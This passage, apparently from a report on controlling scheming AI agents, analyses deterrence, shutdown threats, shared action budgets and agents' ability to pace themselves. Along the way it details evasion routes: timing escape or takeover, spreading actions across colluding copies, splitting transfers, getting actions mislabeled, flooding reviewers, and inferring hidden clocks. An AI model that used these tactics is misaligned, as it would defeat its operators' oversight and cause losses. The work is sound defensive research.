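Dresher's inspector had to be present when a violation happened. An operator with reliable logs that the model can't alter can discover one weeks later, but by then the harm may be complete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers this problem for agents that write code, since an agent's code could reach a product between detection and shutdown. It proposes reviewing the code before release, so that a slow response by staff delays the release instead of letting harmful code through. If staff find a problem later, they trace everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline, remove it from every build, and hold it until they have checked it again.

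That works for code because staff can remove it later. They can't recall a payment or an email, so under Malhotra's undo test those actions need approval beforehand.

The inspection game can represent late detection with a lower penalty factor, F. If a model loses only its gain when the team catches it, F is zero, and two reviews in ten days leave an expected loss of 0.80, compared with 0.64 when F is 1. If the model has already secured half of its gain by the time the team responds, F is −0.5, and the expected loss is 0.89.

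The game may also continue after the inspector catches a violation, as it does in several versions that von Stengel cites. An operator is playing such a version if they treat a violation as a malfunction, restart the agent and return it to work, or if they stop one agent while others run on the same scheming model.

### What the model has to lose

For a scheming model, the equivalent of a smuggler's fine is losing whatever it could have achieved by staying in place. Suppose a violation now is worth g to the model and staying in place is worth W. If the chance of detection is p and detection means permanent shutdown, the model gains by violating when (1 − p) × g is greater than p × W. The penalty factor is W/g. With a 20% chance of detection, the threat of shutdown deters the model only if W is at least four times g.

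The same threat therefore has little effect on a model that expects the operator to replace it tomorrow, and much more on one that expects a valuable opportunity next year. But the second model complies because it intends to use that opportunity, so deterrence may only postpone the harm.

Larger penalties can also change the inspector's behaviour. Tsebelis applied inspection games to criminal justice and argued, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues report, that changing the penalty affects how often the authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. If potential offenders become more cautious, the authorities have less reason to inspect, so they cut back until offending is attractive again. An operator who has committed to a fixed review probability doesn't cut back, so a larger penalty still deters.

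When the number of reviews is fixed, reviewing less often early on leaves more reviews for later. In the ten-day example, raising F from 1 to 10 lowers the best probability of a first-day review from 18% to 8%, and the chance that both reviews are used up before the last day falls from 64% to 15%.

### When waiting pays

A model benefits from passing up an opportunity today only if the later gain, multiplied by the chance that the model is still in place to collect it, exceeds the gain available now. If an operator has a 5% chance of replacing the model each month, the chance that it survives a year is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%, so a gain a year from now must be at least 1.85 times as large as the gain available today. The 5% figure is illustrative, and the required gain depends heavily on it.

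| Monthly chance of replacement | Gain needed after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times | 1.13 times | 1.27 times |
| 5% | 1.36 times | 1.85 times | 3.42 times |
| 10% | 1.88 times | 3.54 times | 12.5 times |
| 20% | 3.81 times | 14.6 times | 212 times |

If the operator caps carry-over, the larger gain has to come from something other than saved actions, such as a finished plan, wider permissions or a period when nobody is reviewing logs.

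*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns the same reward and faces the same risk of shutdown at every step. At any step, it can escape human control for good by giving up a fixed amount of reward once. It does best by escaping immediately or never, because each step presents the same choice as the last and waiting only adds risk. If the shutdown risk is 1% per step and the AI values a reward one step later at 99% of a reward now, it escapes if doing so requires giving up less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With a shutdown risk of 10%, the same formula gives about 90 steps. A greater risk of shutdown makes escape more attractive because the AI expects less reward from staying under human control.

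Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds, which removes the main reason to wait. He notes that delay could be worthwhile if the odds of success improved or the cost fell. Suppose the chance of success starts at 10% and rises by two percentage points a month, while the monthly chance of replacement is 5%. Waiting another month is worthwhile until the chance of success reaches 38%, so the model waits 14 months. If the monthly chance of replacement is 15%, the model acts after one month, with a 12% chance of success. Frequent replacement leads the model to act while it is still likely to fail, but doesn't remove the incentive to act.

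### Whether a scheming model would wait

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examines whether a model would gain more by behaving well in training and seeking power later than by pursuing its goals immediately. He estimates a probability of about 25% that a model would behave well for this reason if it were goal-directed, aware of its situation and trained with standard methods. Many of his reasons for doubt concern how much the model would gain by waiting.

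Replacement is one of them. In his example, which used models that were hypothetical at the time, GPT-6 can't escape OpenAI's control, but GPT-8 can two years later. GPT-6 gains by hiding its goals only if GPT-8 will do something to advance those goals. GPT-6 might try to influence how OpenAI trains GPT-7, but it would have to do so under monitoring, and GPT-7 would then have to pass that influence on to GPT-8.

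The model also has to care about events that far ahead. Carlsmith imagines one that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to wait for the escape. The size of a model's ambitions matters too. A model that wants as many paperclips as possible, for all time, might accept a tiny chance of taking over the world instead of making a dozen paperclips now, but one that wants at least one paperclip would do better to make it now. Carlsmith points out that most people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company because the attempt is costly and likely to fail.

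Other considerations favour waiting. If doing its assigned work well already satisfies most of what the model wants, it gives up little by behaving well. Carlsmith also observes that an agent with very little power may do best by pursuing whatever gives it more power later. A tight rate limit or budget reduces what the model can gain today, so a later opportunity doesn't have to be large to be worth waiting for. If the model expects its operator to raise the limit tenfold within a year, waiting can easily clear the 1.85 threshold. The limit still prevents harm in the meantime, but good behaviour under it is poor evidence of how the model will behave once the operator raises it.

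The forum post *can the ai afford to wait* argues that waiting may be riskier for an AI than many accounts of scheming assume. Further training could change its goals, and its developers could abandon it for commercial reasons. The post's guess is that training is the greater threat. How long the AI should wait would depend on how quickly its goals drift compared with how quickly its chances of a successful takeover improve. If the drift is fast, takeover attempts could come from earlier and weaker systems than people expect.

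Commenters disagreed about whether an early system would make this calculation. One expected some systems to act too early and others to wait too long. Another replied that any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over would probably be quite rational. The first commenter answered that such a system could be rational about the world and still reason badly about its own future goals, since training may never have selected for that skill. An operator can't settle this in advance, so a check that works only against a model with perfect timing, or only against an impatient one, is not enough on its own.

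Replacement also matters less to a model whose successors share its goals. Carlsmith finds this one of the more worrying possibilities because he expects successive models' values to be closer to each other's than to a human's. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, however, argues that if training produces one of many possible goals more or less at random, two scheming models are unlikely to end up with the same one. Developers could make this even less likely by changing the training data between generations. An early model might try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to do in secret what the company had already failed to do when training the early model.

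On this view, a scheming model that expects replacement has poor prospects whether it acts or waits. Guive's *testing for scheming with model deletion* proposes using such a situation as a test, by credibly threatening a model with deletion and letting the outcome depend on its response. One commenter replied that developers could pay the model to reveal its misalignment, which wouldn't require deleting it. Redwood Research proposes deals of that kind, in which the company donates to a foundation that represents the model's interests and most of the money stays in escrow until people can verify that the model cooperated. The model would still be waiting for a later reward, but it would no longer need to harm anyone to get it. Redwood Research thinks the main obstacle is convincing the model that the company will pay.

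## A simulation of many agents that each keep within their own limits

A scheming model that can't wait may be able to spread its project among many agents instead. If each agent has its own rate limit, the token-bucket bound applies to each one separately, so fifty agents can together take fifty times as many actions as one in the same period without triggering any of their limits.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company in this position. It compares separate limits for each agent with a shared budget, a single running account that covers the actions of all agents serving the same owner.

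### Fifty purchasing agents

Each simulated agent buys supplies for one product line. It can place orders of up to $50,000, subject to its own rate limit. A typical order costs about $15,000, and on average the company could recover 75% of the price if it reversed the order. The exposure from an order is the part of the price that the company can't recover. The company tolerates a total exposure of $250,000 over a trading day.

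The simulation runs for 1,000 time steps. At most steps, each agent has a 0.05% chance of placing an order. Then news of a supplier's price increase gives every agent a reason to buy, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents place about 24 orders during the 950 ordinary steps and 125 during the other 50.

Under individual limits, every order went through, since the average agent placed only two or three during the price alert, too few to trigger the rate limits. Exposure exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. Under a shared budget of $250,000, exposure stayed within the tolerance in every run, averaging about 48% of it.

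The difference grows with the number of agents, because the tolerance stays the same while each extra agent adds about $12,000 of exposure.

| Number of agents | Exposure under individual limits | Exposure under a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | within the tolerance | about 0.48 times the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times | about 0.48 times |
| 200 | 9.7 times | about 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times | about 0.48 times |

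These figures depend on the simulation's assumption that all the agents want to buy at once. To see whether real agents behave similarly, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In simulated customer service, the task largely determined which external action any agent took. In tests where agents doing different jobs came across the same planted malicious instruction, an average of 84% took the same external action. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found something similar in simulated financial markets, where more capable models made more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

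None of those agents was known to be scheming. But copies of a scheming model might choose the same moment to act without exchanging messages, since they would share the same goals and could be reacting to the same news.

### Reserving before acting

The shared budget works because the software charges for each order before the order goes out:

1. An agent proposes an order. The software identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, and ignores any label the agent supplies. If it can't identify the type, it assumes the most expensive one that fits.
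2. A pricing service sets a charge that the loss should stay below 95% of the time. In the simulation, this is 52% of the order's price.
3. The software checks the accounts of the agent, of the project it is working on, and of the owner. If the charge would take any of them over its budget, the software refuses the order.
4. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three accounts and lets the order proceed.
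5. When the order goes through, the software converts the reservation into a permanent charge. If the agent cancels the order, the software releases the reservation.

The software performs the third and fourth steps as a single operation that no other request can interrupt. Suppose the company has used $240,000 of its budget and two agents each propose a $15,000 order, with a charge of $7,800 per order. The first order takes the total to $247,800. The second would take it to $255,600, so the software refuses it. If the software had checked both orders before reserving money for either, it would have approved both.

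The average of 0.48 follows from the size of the charge. When the charges add up to $250,000, the orders add up to about $481,000. The company loses a quarter of that on average, or about $120,000, which is 0.48 times the tolerance. Adding agents increases competition for the budget but doesn't enlarge it.

Dividing the $250,000 equally among the agents would also cap the total, but each would get only $5,000. That is less than the charge for a typical order, so more than half of all orders would fail even on a quiet day.

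Reservations are harder to manage when it is unclear whether an action took place. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of two payments, one each. One agent requests its payment and gets no reply. The software treats the request as failed and returns the payment to the budget, and the other agent spends it as well as its own. The delayed request then goes through, for a total of three payments. A scheming model that could influence when replies arrive might cause this deliberately.

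Zhu and Wang's software keeps the charge in place until it has proof that the payment either happened or can no longer happen. If it never gets that proof, it writes off that part of the budget. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest releasing old reservations when the budget runs low, but by Zhu and Wang's rule this is safe only for orders the software hasn't yet sent.

### Who keeps the count

A simpler approach, telling the agents how much of the shared budget remains and relying on them to stop, mostly failed when Heng (2026) tested it in *Global Coherence*. Heng gave a team of three language-model agents a shared limit of 20 commands. One agent planned, another ran the commands, and the third checked the results. Without a running count, the team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times its allowance. When the agents were shown the count as they worked, they still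 exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, every trial stopped at exactly 20, and average progress on the task did not fall.

Five runs per condition are too few to estimate how often such teams overspend or to rule out a loss of progress. They do show that ordinary agents with no hidden goal can overspend a shared budget even while looking at the balance. Each agent had good reasons for its own commands, but no agent was responsible for keeping the team within the limit.

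*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had earlier proposed a collective budget for irreversible actions by military AI. Each action gets a score from 0, for something fully reversible, to 1, for something like authorising a weapon's release. When an agent's total reaches its budget, the agent must pause and ask a person for a new authorisation. A second budget covers the whole group, so that many small totals can't add up to a large one. Each agent keeps its own running total, which a scheming agent might alter, and the agency that buys the system has to verify that nothing can bypass the enforcement.

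Software that keeps the count outside the agents can still have errors. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library in which an agent can delegate work together with part of its budget. The library subtracts that part from the agent's own allowance, so the two agents can't both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, which increased the delegating agent's allowance when subtracted. An ordinary agent would rarely try this, but a model looking for extra allowance might. The next version fixed the error.

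### One transfer in many pieces

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated an attack in which colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into at least 30 pieces, each within the $50,000 cap. Every piece passed the individual limits, and total exposure rose from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance. This increase is expected, since a quarter of $1.5 million is $375,000, or 1.5 times the tolerance.

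The shared budget let through only $459,000 of the $1.5 million, however finely the attackers divided it. As with the running totals in Chen's design, splitting the amount doesn't lower the total charge. Here, that is because the charge is a percentage of the amount. The owner's account extends this protection to pieces from different agents.

The attackers still moved $459,000, and the charges for that used about $239,000 of the budget, leaving very little for honest agents that wanted to buy afterwards. Limiting each agent to 5% of the shared budget reduced the amount the attackers moved to $200,000. Total exposure stayed within the tolerance even with 40 agents colluding. But with a 5% limit, 20 colluding agents can still claim the whole budget and leave nothing for honest agents.

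### Waiting for losses to appear

A circuit breaker halts all the agents once the observed loss reaches a set level. It needs no estimates of the loss each order might cause, and it doesn't interfere with ordinary work until something has gone wrong. In the simulation, a breaker that was set at the tolerance and observed losses instantly held exposure to 1.03 times the tolerance. The excess occurs because the breaker responds only after an order has gone through.

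With the breaker delayed by 50 steps, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, compared with 2.4 times under individual limits alone. The price alert also lasts 50 steps, so the rush of orders is over by the time the delayed breaker halts the agents. A scheming model could lengthen the delay by choosing actions whose costs take time to appear, such as signing a contract with penalties that fall due next year.

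The trading firm Knight Capital relied on late monitoring in August 2012, when a faulty update made its software send millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US market regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), the unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that was not connected to the software sending the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

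Knight also had limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count outstanding orders. A reservation would have counted those orders as soon as the software sent them. The failure was an accident, and nobody at Knight was trying to hide it.

### What the shared budget costs in useful work

The shared budget of $250,000 allowed all the ordinary orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders during it. Some of the refused orders may have been good decisions, since buying before prices rise further can save money. The software refuses them regardless of merit because the budget leaves no room for further losses.

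Halving the budget still let 93% of ordinary orders through. Doubling it allowed more orders during the alert, but exposure exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. In every case, once the agents had used up the budget, even routine purchases had to wait until it refilled.

When some agents exhaust a shared budget, the harm may fall on others. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) repeats an anecdote about a student who accidentally used up an entire course's token budget. It also notes that when a usage limit cuts agents off partway through a job, the tokens they have already spent on it are wasted.

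Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tried giving each project its own budget within the company's. When all projects shared a single budget and one misbehaved, another could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting each project to 60% of the company's budget raised that to 89%, and the projects together still stayed within the company's budget.

The simulation also included exceptions: after the budget ran out, a person or other authority could approve up to 50 further orders per period from a separate account. This let 93% of orders after the alert go ahead but added $75,000 in exposure. The measure of overspending excludes approved exposure because the company has chosen to accept that risk. The company still bears the loss if a reviewer approves a harmful order from a scheming model, so the safety of the exceptions depends on how well people review them. A model might deliberately use up the budget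 so that reviewers face a queue of urgent requests and have less time for each.

The accounting takes little computing time. Reserving and confirming a charge took a median of 2.6 millionths of a second on one machine, though this test kept everything in memory. A system that could recover from a crash would also have to save each charge to disk. Machines sharing a budget would need to stay in contact. Zhu and Wang prove that a machine that loses contact can safely spend only the part of the budget it received in advance.

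### A harmful project spread over several periods

A shared budget stops a model from getting a larger allowance by using more agents, but the model can still get more by waiting for the budget to refill. In one test, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler spread a harmful campaign over three periods, each with a fresh budget, and 72% of the campaign went through.

In the simulation, a longer-term budget of 1.5 times the tolerance across all three periods either shut down ordinary work or made no difference, depending on the conditions. It shut down ordinary work because ordinary orders use about 85% of the budget in each period, so they need about 2.55 times the tolerance over three periods. A long-term budget large enough for those orders would also allow a campaign of similar size, unless the software had some other way to tell the two apart.

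A company with less routine spending could tighten its long-term budget further. If routine orders used only 20% of each period's allowance, a long-term budget of 1.5 times the tolerance would be more than twice what those orders need and would still halve what a patient model could spend. When agents do more legitimate work, a harmful campaign can resemble that work more closely.

### When the charges are wrong

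Like Zhang and colleagues' ledger, the shared budget bounds losses only if the charges are high enough. When the software charged half the correct amount, exposure exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, about as often as when the budget was twice as large. Charging four times the correct amount blocked 95% of the proposed spending. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend erring on the high side, because an operator will quickly notice blocked work but will get no warning that charges are too low.

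Charges can also become too low when conditions change. In one test, the company could recover only 25% of an order's price during the price alert, instead of the usual 75%. Exposure then exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, while the account showed everything within budget. Raising the charges once the software detected the change helped only if detection was almost immediate. A delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the change. About 25 orders arrive in ten steps of the alert, enough to use up most of a full budget before the new charges apply.

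A scheming model could pick orders from which the company can recover nothing. If each order is charged at 52% of its price, the budget allows about $481,000 of orders, so the model could cause losses of 1.9 times the tolerance while staying within the budget. Charging the full price would prevent this, but ordinary orders in the simulation come to about $410,000 per period, and a $250,000 budget would then block roughly 40% of them. In a test that mixed refundable and final purchases, charging each type according to its likely loss allowed 1.8 times as much spending as charging the full price.

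That advantage depends on the software assigning the right type to each action. When attackers got final transfers classified as refundable, they moved $1 million, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The design tries to prevent this by taking the type from a trusted list of tools and requests. The safeguard therefore also depends on the people who write and audit that list, because a mistake in it affects every agent that uses the mislabeled tool.

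### Agents that don't plan

The purchasing agents in the simulation are simple programs that place orders at random. They don't know how much of the budget remains or change their behaviour after a refusal. The attackers also follow scripts. Except in the tests of pricing errors, the researchers gave the software correct charges, which a real company would have to estimate. From the 300 runs without an overspend, they calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate of overspending is at most 1.3%. That figure accounts for chance in the timing and size of orders, but not for an opponent that looks for weaknesses.

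Real models do respond to refusals, and they respond differently. In Chen's live database test, the three models varied in how many more actions they proposed after the software refused one. A model that kept proposing actions would compete harder for what remained of a shared budget. A scheming model might instead stop proposing actions until the budget refilled, which none of the simulated agents can do.

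The software refuses any order that would push total charges over the ceiling, however the agents behave. A planning model would therefore look for actions whose charges are too low, or for a way to have them charged to someone else's account. If the software mistakes two groups of agents with the same owner for separate customers, each group gets its own $250,000 budget, and the owner's exposure can double without either account exceeding its budget.

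## Experiments on whether models track and pace their own budgets

A model that plans to wait until its budget refills needs to know roughly how much is left and how quickly time is passing, and it has to hold back in the meantime. Suppose a limit adds 20 permits an hour, and a model with no permits left believes that an hour has passed when only half an hour has. It expects 20 permits but has only 10, so it runs into refusals that an engineer may notice. If it makes the opposite mistake, it stays within the limit but works at half the allowed speed.

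Several experiments published in 2026 measured these skills, mostly because users want agents that keep to a schedule and don't waste money. The tasks gave the agents nothing to hide, so the results show how well a model could pace itself but not whether it would do so to work against its operator.

### Working for a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested whether agents can work for as long as a user asks. They ran each agent three times on each of 222 tasks, requesting a different duration each time. The tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and ranged from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. The requested durations ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and the longest for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could check a clock, but nothing stopped them when the requested time was up. A timer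 they could not access recorded when they finished, and a hidden cut-off ended a run only at twice the task's longest requested duration.

The agents were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which ran in Claude Code. Codex and Claude Code are the companies' own harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. The results cover 1,991 runs.

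| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical miss | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

The typical miss is the geometric mean of the factor by which runs were longer or shorter than requested. A value of 2 means that runs typically lasted twice or half as long as requested.

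The last column compares runs of the same task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko assume that runtime grows as a power of the requested time, where an exponent of 1 means the agent follows the request fully and 0 means it ignores it. The exponents are 0.90 for Astra, 0.58 for Sol and 0.24 for Fable, and raising 16 to these powers gives the figures in the table. Pooling all the tasks would overstate how closely the agents follow the request, because the longer requests went to harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Fable's exponent rises to 0.59 in the pooled data.

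Astra missed the 5% band in 247 runs, but 226 of those ran late, mostly by a small amount on a task's shortest request. A model that spaced its actions with the same bias would tend to leave slightly longer gaps than a rate limit requires, so it would lose a little speed but rarely trigger a refusal.

Fable overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after about 30% of the requested time. It mostly took as long as the task needed. On open-ended work, where there is always more to improve, its exponent was 0.77, which means it ran about 8.5 times longer when asked to work 16 times longer. On one programming-contest problem, requests of 10, 40 and 150 minutes led to runs of 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes. Its score of 4% is therefore weak evidence that Fable can't pace itself, since it had finished many of the tasks when it stopped.

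Fable ran in a different software harness from the other two models, which might have caused the gap. To test this, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. Changing the harness moved each model's exponent by about 0.15, while the models differed by about 0.7 in both harnesses. Astra was on time in 61% of these runs in Codex and 27% in Claude Code, while Fable was on time in 1% and 5%, respectively.

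The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may account for some of Astra's decline. When Astra repeated 20 question runs in Codex through that provider, 7 were on time, down from 12. An operator who measures pacing in one harness can expect these two models to rank the same way in the other, but the exact figures may differ.

A clock helps a model keep to a time limit only if the model checks it. When a user gave Fable 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question in Codex, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time, started counting from that check, and answered after 15 minutes. An overrun like this misses the deadline but doesn't exceed a limit on actions, because the model takes no actions while it thinks. It could exceed a compute cap, which counts the thinking.

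### Waiting without working

Some runs ended on time because the agent waited. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 158 Astra runs from their transcripts and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept until the time was up. All 14 were among the 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks, which involve tools and several steps. In another 24, Astra re-checked earlier work, and in the remaining 11 it was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time agentic runs. Fable had only four such runs and was working in all of them.

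A user who pays for an hour of work may feel cheated if the agent sleeps for 40 minutes of it. Under an hourly rate limit, the same behaviour lets an agent wait for its next allowance. Ordinary software routinely does this when it receives a "retry later" response from a service. A model that can write programs can also use a short script to time the wait with the computer's clock, so a poor sense of time matters less than these scores suggest.

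For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested working time as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. On some tasks, though, stopping early led to a much lower score. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

### Hiding the clock and the balance

If models need a clock to pace themselves, an operator might try removing it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested part of this idea on 23 tasks by asking agents how long a finished run had taken, removing information in stages. Agents with a tool that reported elapsed time were almost exactly right. They remained accurate without the tool when the rest of the session was left intact, and Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07.

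The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed timestamps and other explicit time cues from the transcripts. Sol's typical error rose about fivefold, to a factor of 5.38. Astra's rose about 2.5-fold and Fable's about 1.9-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6. In 29 of 46 cases, Astra at first gave no number and answered only when asked again for a best estimate.

Short science questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Without them, estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. The same stage also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, so missing time cues may not explain the whole decline. Judging the length of a finished run is also different from pacing a live one, where an agent can look for new cues.

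Even if an operator could remove every cue about the time, this would strengthen a rate limit only modestly. Suppose the limit is 100 calls an hour, and a model without a clock can misjudge elapsed time by a factor of two. To be sure that none of its calls are blocked, the model has to aim for 50 an hour. The operator could get the same reduction by lowering the limit to 50, and that would work however well the model judges time.

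Hiding the clock does more against a model that wants to act at a particular moment. After eight hours, a model whose estimates are off by a factor of 1.4 might believe that anywhere from 5.7 to 11.2 hours had passed, so it would struggle to time its actions around a midnight reset. An operator can also prevent such timing without hiding the clock, by refilling the allowance continuously.

Removing time cues from a working system would be hard. Every transcript that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko examined contained some, such as tool call durations and times in log files, and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. Even if an operator strips dates from the logs, an agent can still see how many steps it has taken. In an early study, the number of visible events in a session correlated with its length at 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex.

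Hiding the remaining budget achieves little when the limit counts one agent's own actions, because the agent can keep a tally. Tokens are harder to track because the agent can't easily count them as it writes, and a shared budget is harder still because it doesn't see what the other agents use.

Honest agents lose a good deal when operators hide clocks and balances. They can't follow a request to work for an hour or wrap up before a cut-off they don't see coming. Logs without times are also much less useful for finding out which fault caused which. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report that an earlier test, TicToc, found that agents often fail to refresh old information correctly even when they have timestamps. An operator who hides clocks and balances would accept these drawbacks for an uncertain delay, and would still have to set the limit under the known-rules assumption because the model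 might work out the missing figures.

### Forecasting the cost of a task

Pacing also depends on knowing how much work lies ahead. *AgentTime* also compared agents' forecasts of how long each task would take them with their actual times in separate runs that had no requested duration. Most forecasts were too high: 83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Astra was thus far worse at predicting its own runtime than at working for a requested time.

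Some of this error is easy to correct. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average but rose nearly in proportion to the true runtime, so a model with records of its earlier runs could learn to divide its forecasts by three.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied estimates that agents make partway through a task. It tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. The agents had token budgets for a box-pushing puzzle and for questions that require several searches, 160 turns to repair real software, and separate budgets for money, time and storage to manage a simulated warehouse.

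The researchers first let each agent work without a budget and recorded every step and its cost. They then replayed the record to the same model. At each turn, they told it how much it had used so far and asked it either to give a range for the remaining cost or to say that it couldn't finish within the budget. The estimates came after the run, so they couldn't influence it, and the tokens used for them didn't count towards the cost of the task.

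Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at estimating. The correlation was about 0.35, so differences in task success account for roughly 12% of the variation in estimates. The paper applies this figure to the accuracy of the ranges in one passage and to predictions of success in another, so it is only a rough guide. On the search questions, Opus solved the most (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost in only 23.1% of cases, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet, which solved 71.1%.

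In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models tended to be more optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models' estimates with a simple calculation that projects the average use per turn so far to the end. The models usually did better for storage space, but the calculation was often just as good for money. A model that can do arithmetic can therefore get a usable estimate for some budgets without special insight into its own work.

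Underestimating how many actions a project needs hurts a scheming model more under an action budget than under a rate limit. Suppose a model with a budget of 500 actions starts a harmful project that it expects to take 300. If the project takes 900, the model runs out of actions a little over halfway through. It has left traces of 500 actions, and it may have achieved nothing if the harm comes only on completion. Under a rate limit of 20 actions an hour, the same mistake makes the project take 45 hours instead of 15.

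### Why the two studies give different pictures

*AgentTime* shows a model keeping time almost perfectly, while *BAGEN* shows models that misjudge their budgets and notice too late. The tasks differed, because *BAGEN* asked models to predict a cost, while the best results in *AgentTime* came from following a target with a clock available. The type of task can greatly affect accuracy. Astra typically missed by a factor of 1.18 on requested durations and 2.9 on forecasts. *AgentTime* also tested newer models, as it appeared in October 2026 and *BAGEN* in June, but the studies have no model in common, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gap comes from progress.

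The forecasting errors also differ in direction. Agents in *AgentTime* expected tasks to take longer than they did, while those in *BAGEN* expected to need fewer tokens than they did. Estimates in minutes may draw on how long people take, which is usually much longer. In an early *AgentTime* study of program-building tasks, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 answered "about an hour and a half" for most tasks, although GPT-5.5 finished in 17.5 minutes on average. Another early study asked models how long the same task would take different workers. Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.1, gave a skilled professional about four times as long as itself, and Sol about three times as long. The models therefore don't simply report a human figure, though they may still adjust too little for their own speed. Estimates in tokens have no comparable human figure to draw on. In addition, *BAGEN* asked about partly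 finished runs, and a model that expects its current approach to work may leave out the tokens it would need to try another.

An operator who wants to know how well a model could plan around a limit should therefore test it on that kind of limit. Success at managing hours is weak evidence that a model can manage tokens, and a model that can't predict how much of a resource a project will use may still keep its actions under an hourly ceiling.

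### Training and better pacing

In both studies, the agents determined their own resource use, and the researchers compared it with a request or an estimate. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe two other projects from 2026 that made the budget part of the task. BATS studies how agents plan and use tools within an explicit allowance of tool calls. *Timely Machine* sets budgets in seconds of real time and rewards models that use the whole budget.

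Rewards like that could train models to pace themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that models learn to control their runtime from training tasks that include instructions about duration, though they didn't test this. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make estimates on the box-pushing puzzle. Training on examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Ranges were harder to learn, and after further training with rewards they contained the true cost 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of the trained reward on another, so most of what they learned was specific to the task.

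Developers have good commercial reasons to keep improving models' ability to estimate whether they can finish within budget. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping an agent as soon as it estimated that it couldn't finish would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The agents based their estimates on a running total of what they had used, which an operator would withhold from a model they distrusted.

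Training for honest work could also improve the skills a scheming model needs. If a limit is safe only because the current model paces itself badly, the operator would have to test again with each new model.

### Waiting for a larger reward

A model that saves allowance for later has to pass up something it could have now. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) tested whether agents would wait for a larger reward, using a version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which psychologists offered children one treat immediately or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim one marshmallow and end the game, or keep waiting and receive two at the end. The researchers told it at every step how many minutes had supposedly passed.

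They ran the game 84,540 times with eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek 3.1. Some agents received a persona, such as a child or someone who craves sweets, and some could see what other agents had done. About 82% waited until the end. The paper reports a rate of 17.6% for early claims, but its count of 14,025 is 16.6% of the runs.

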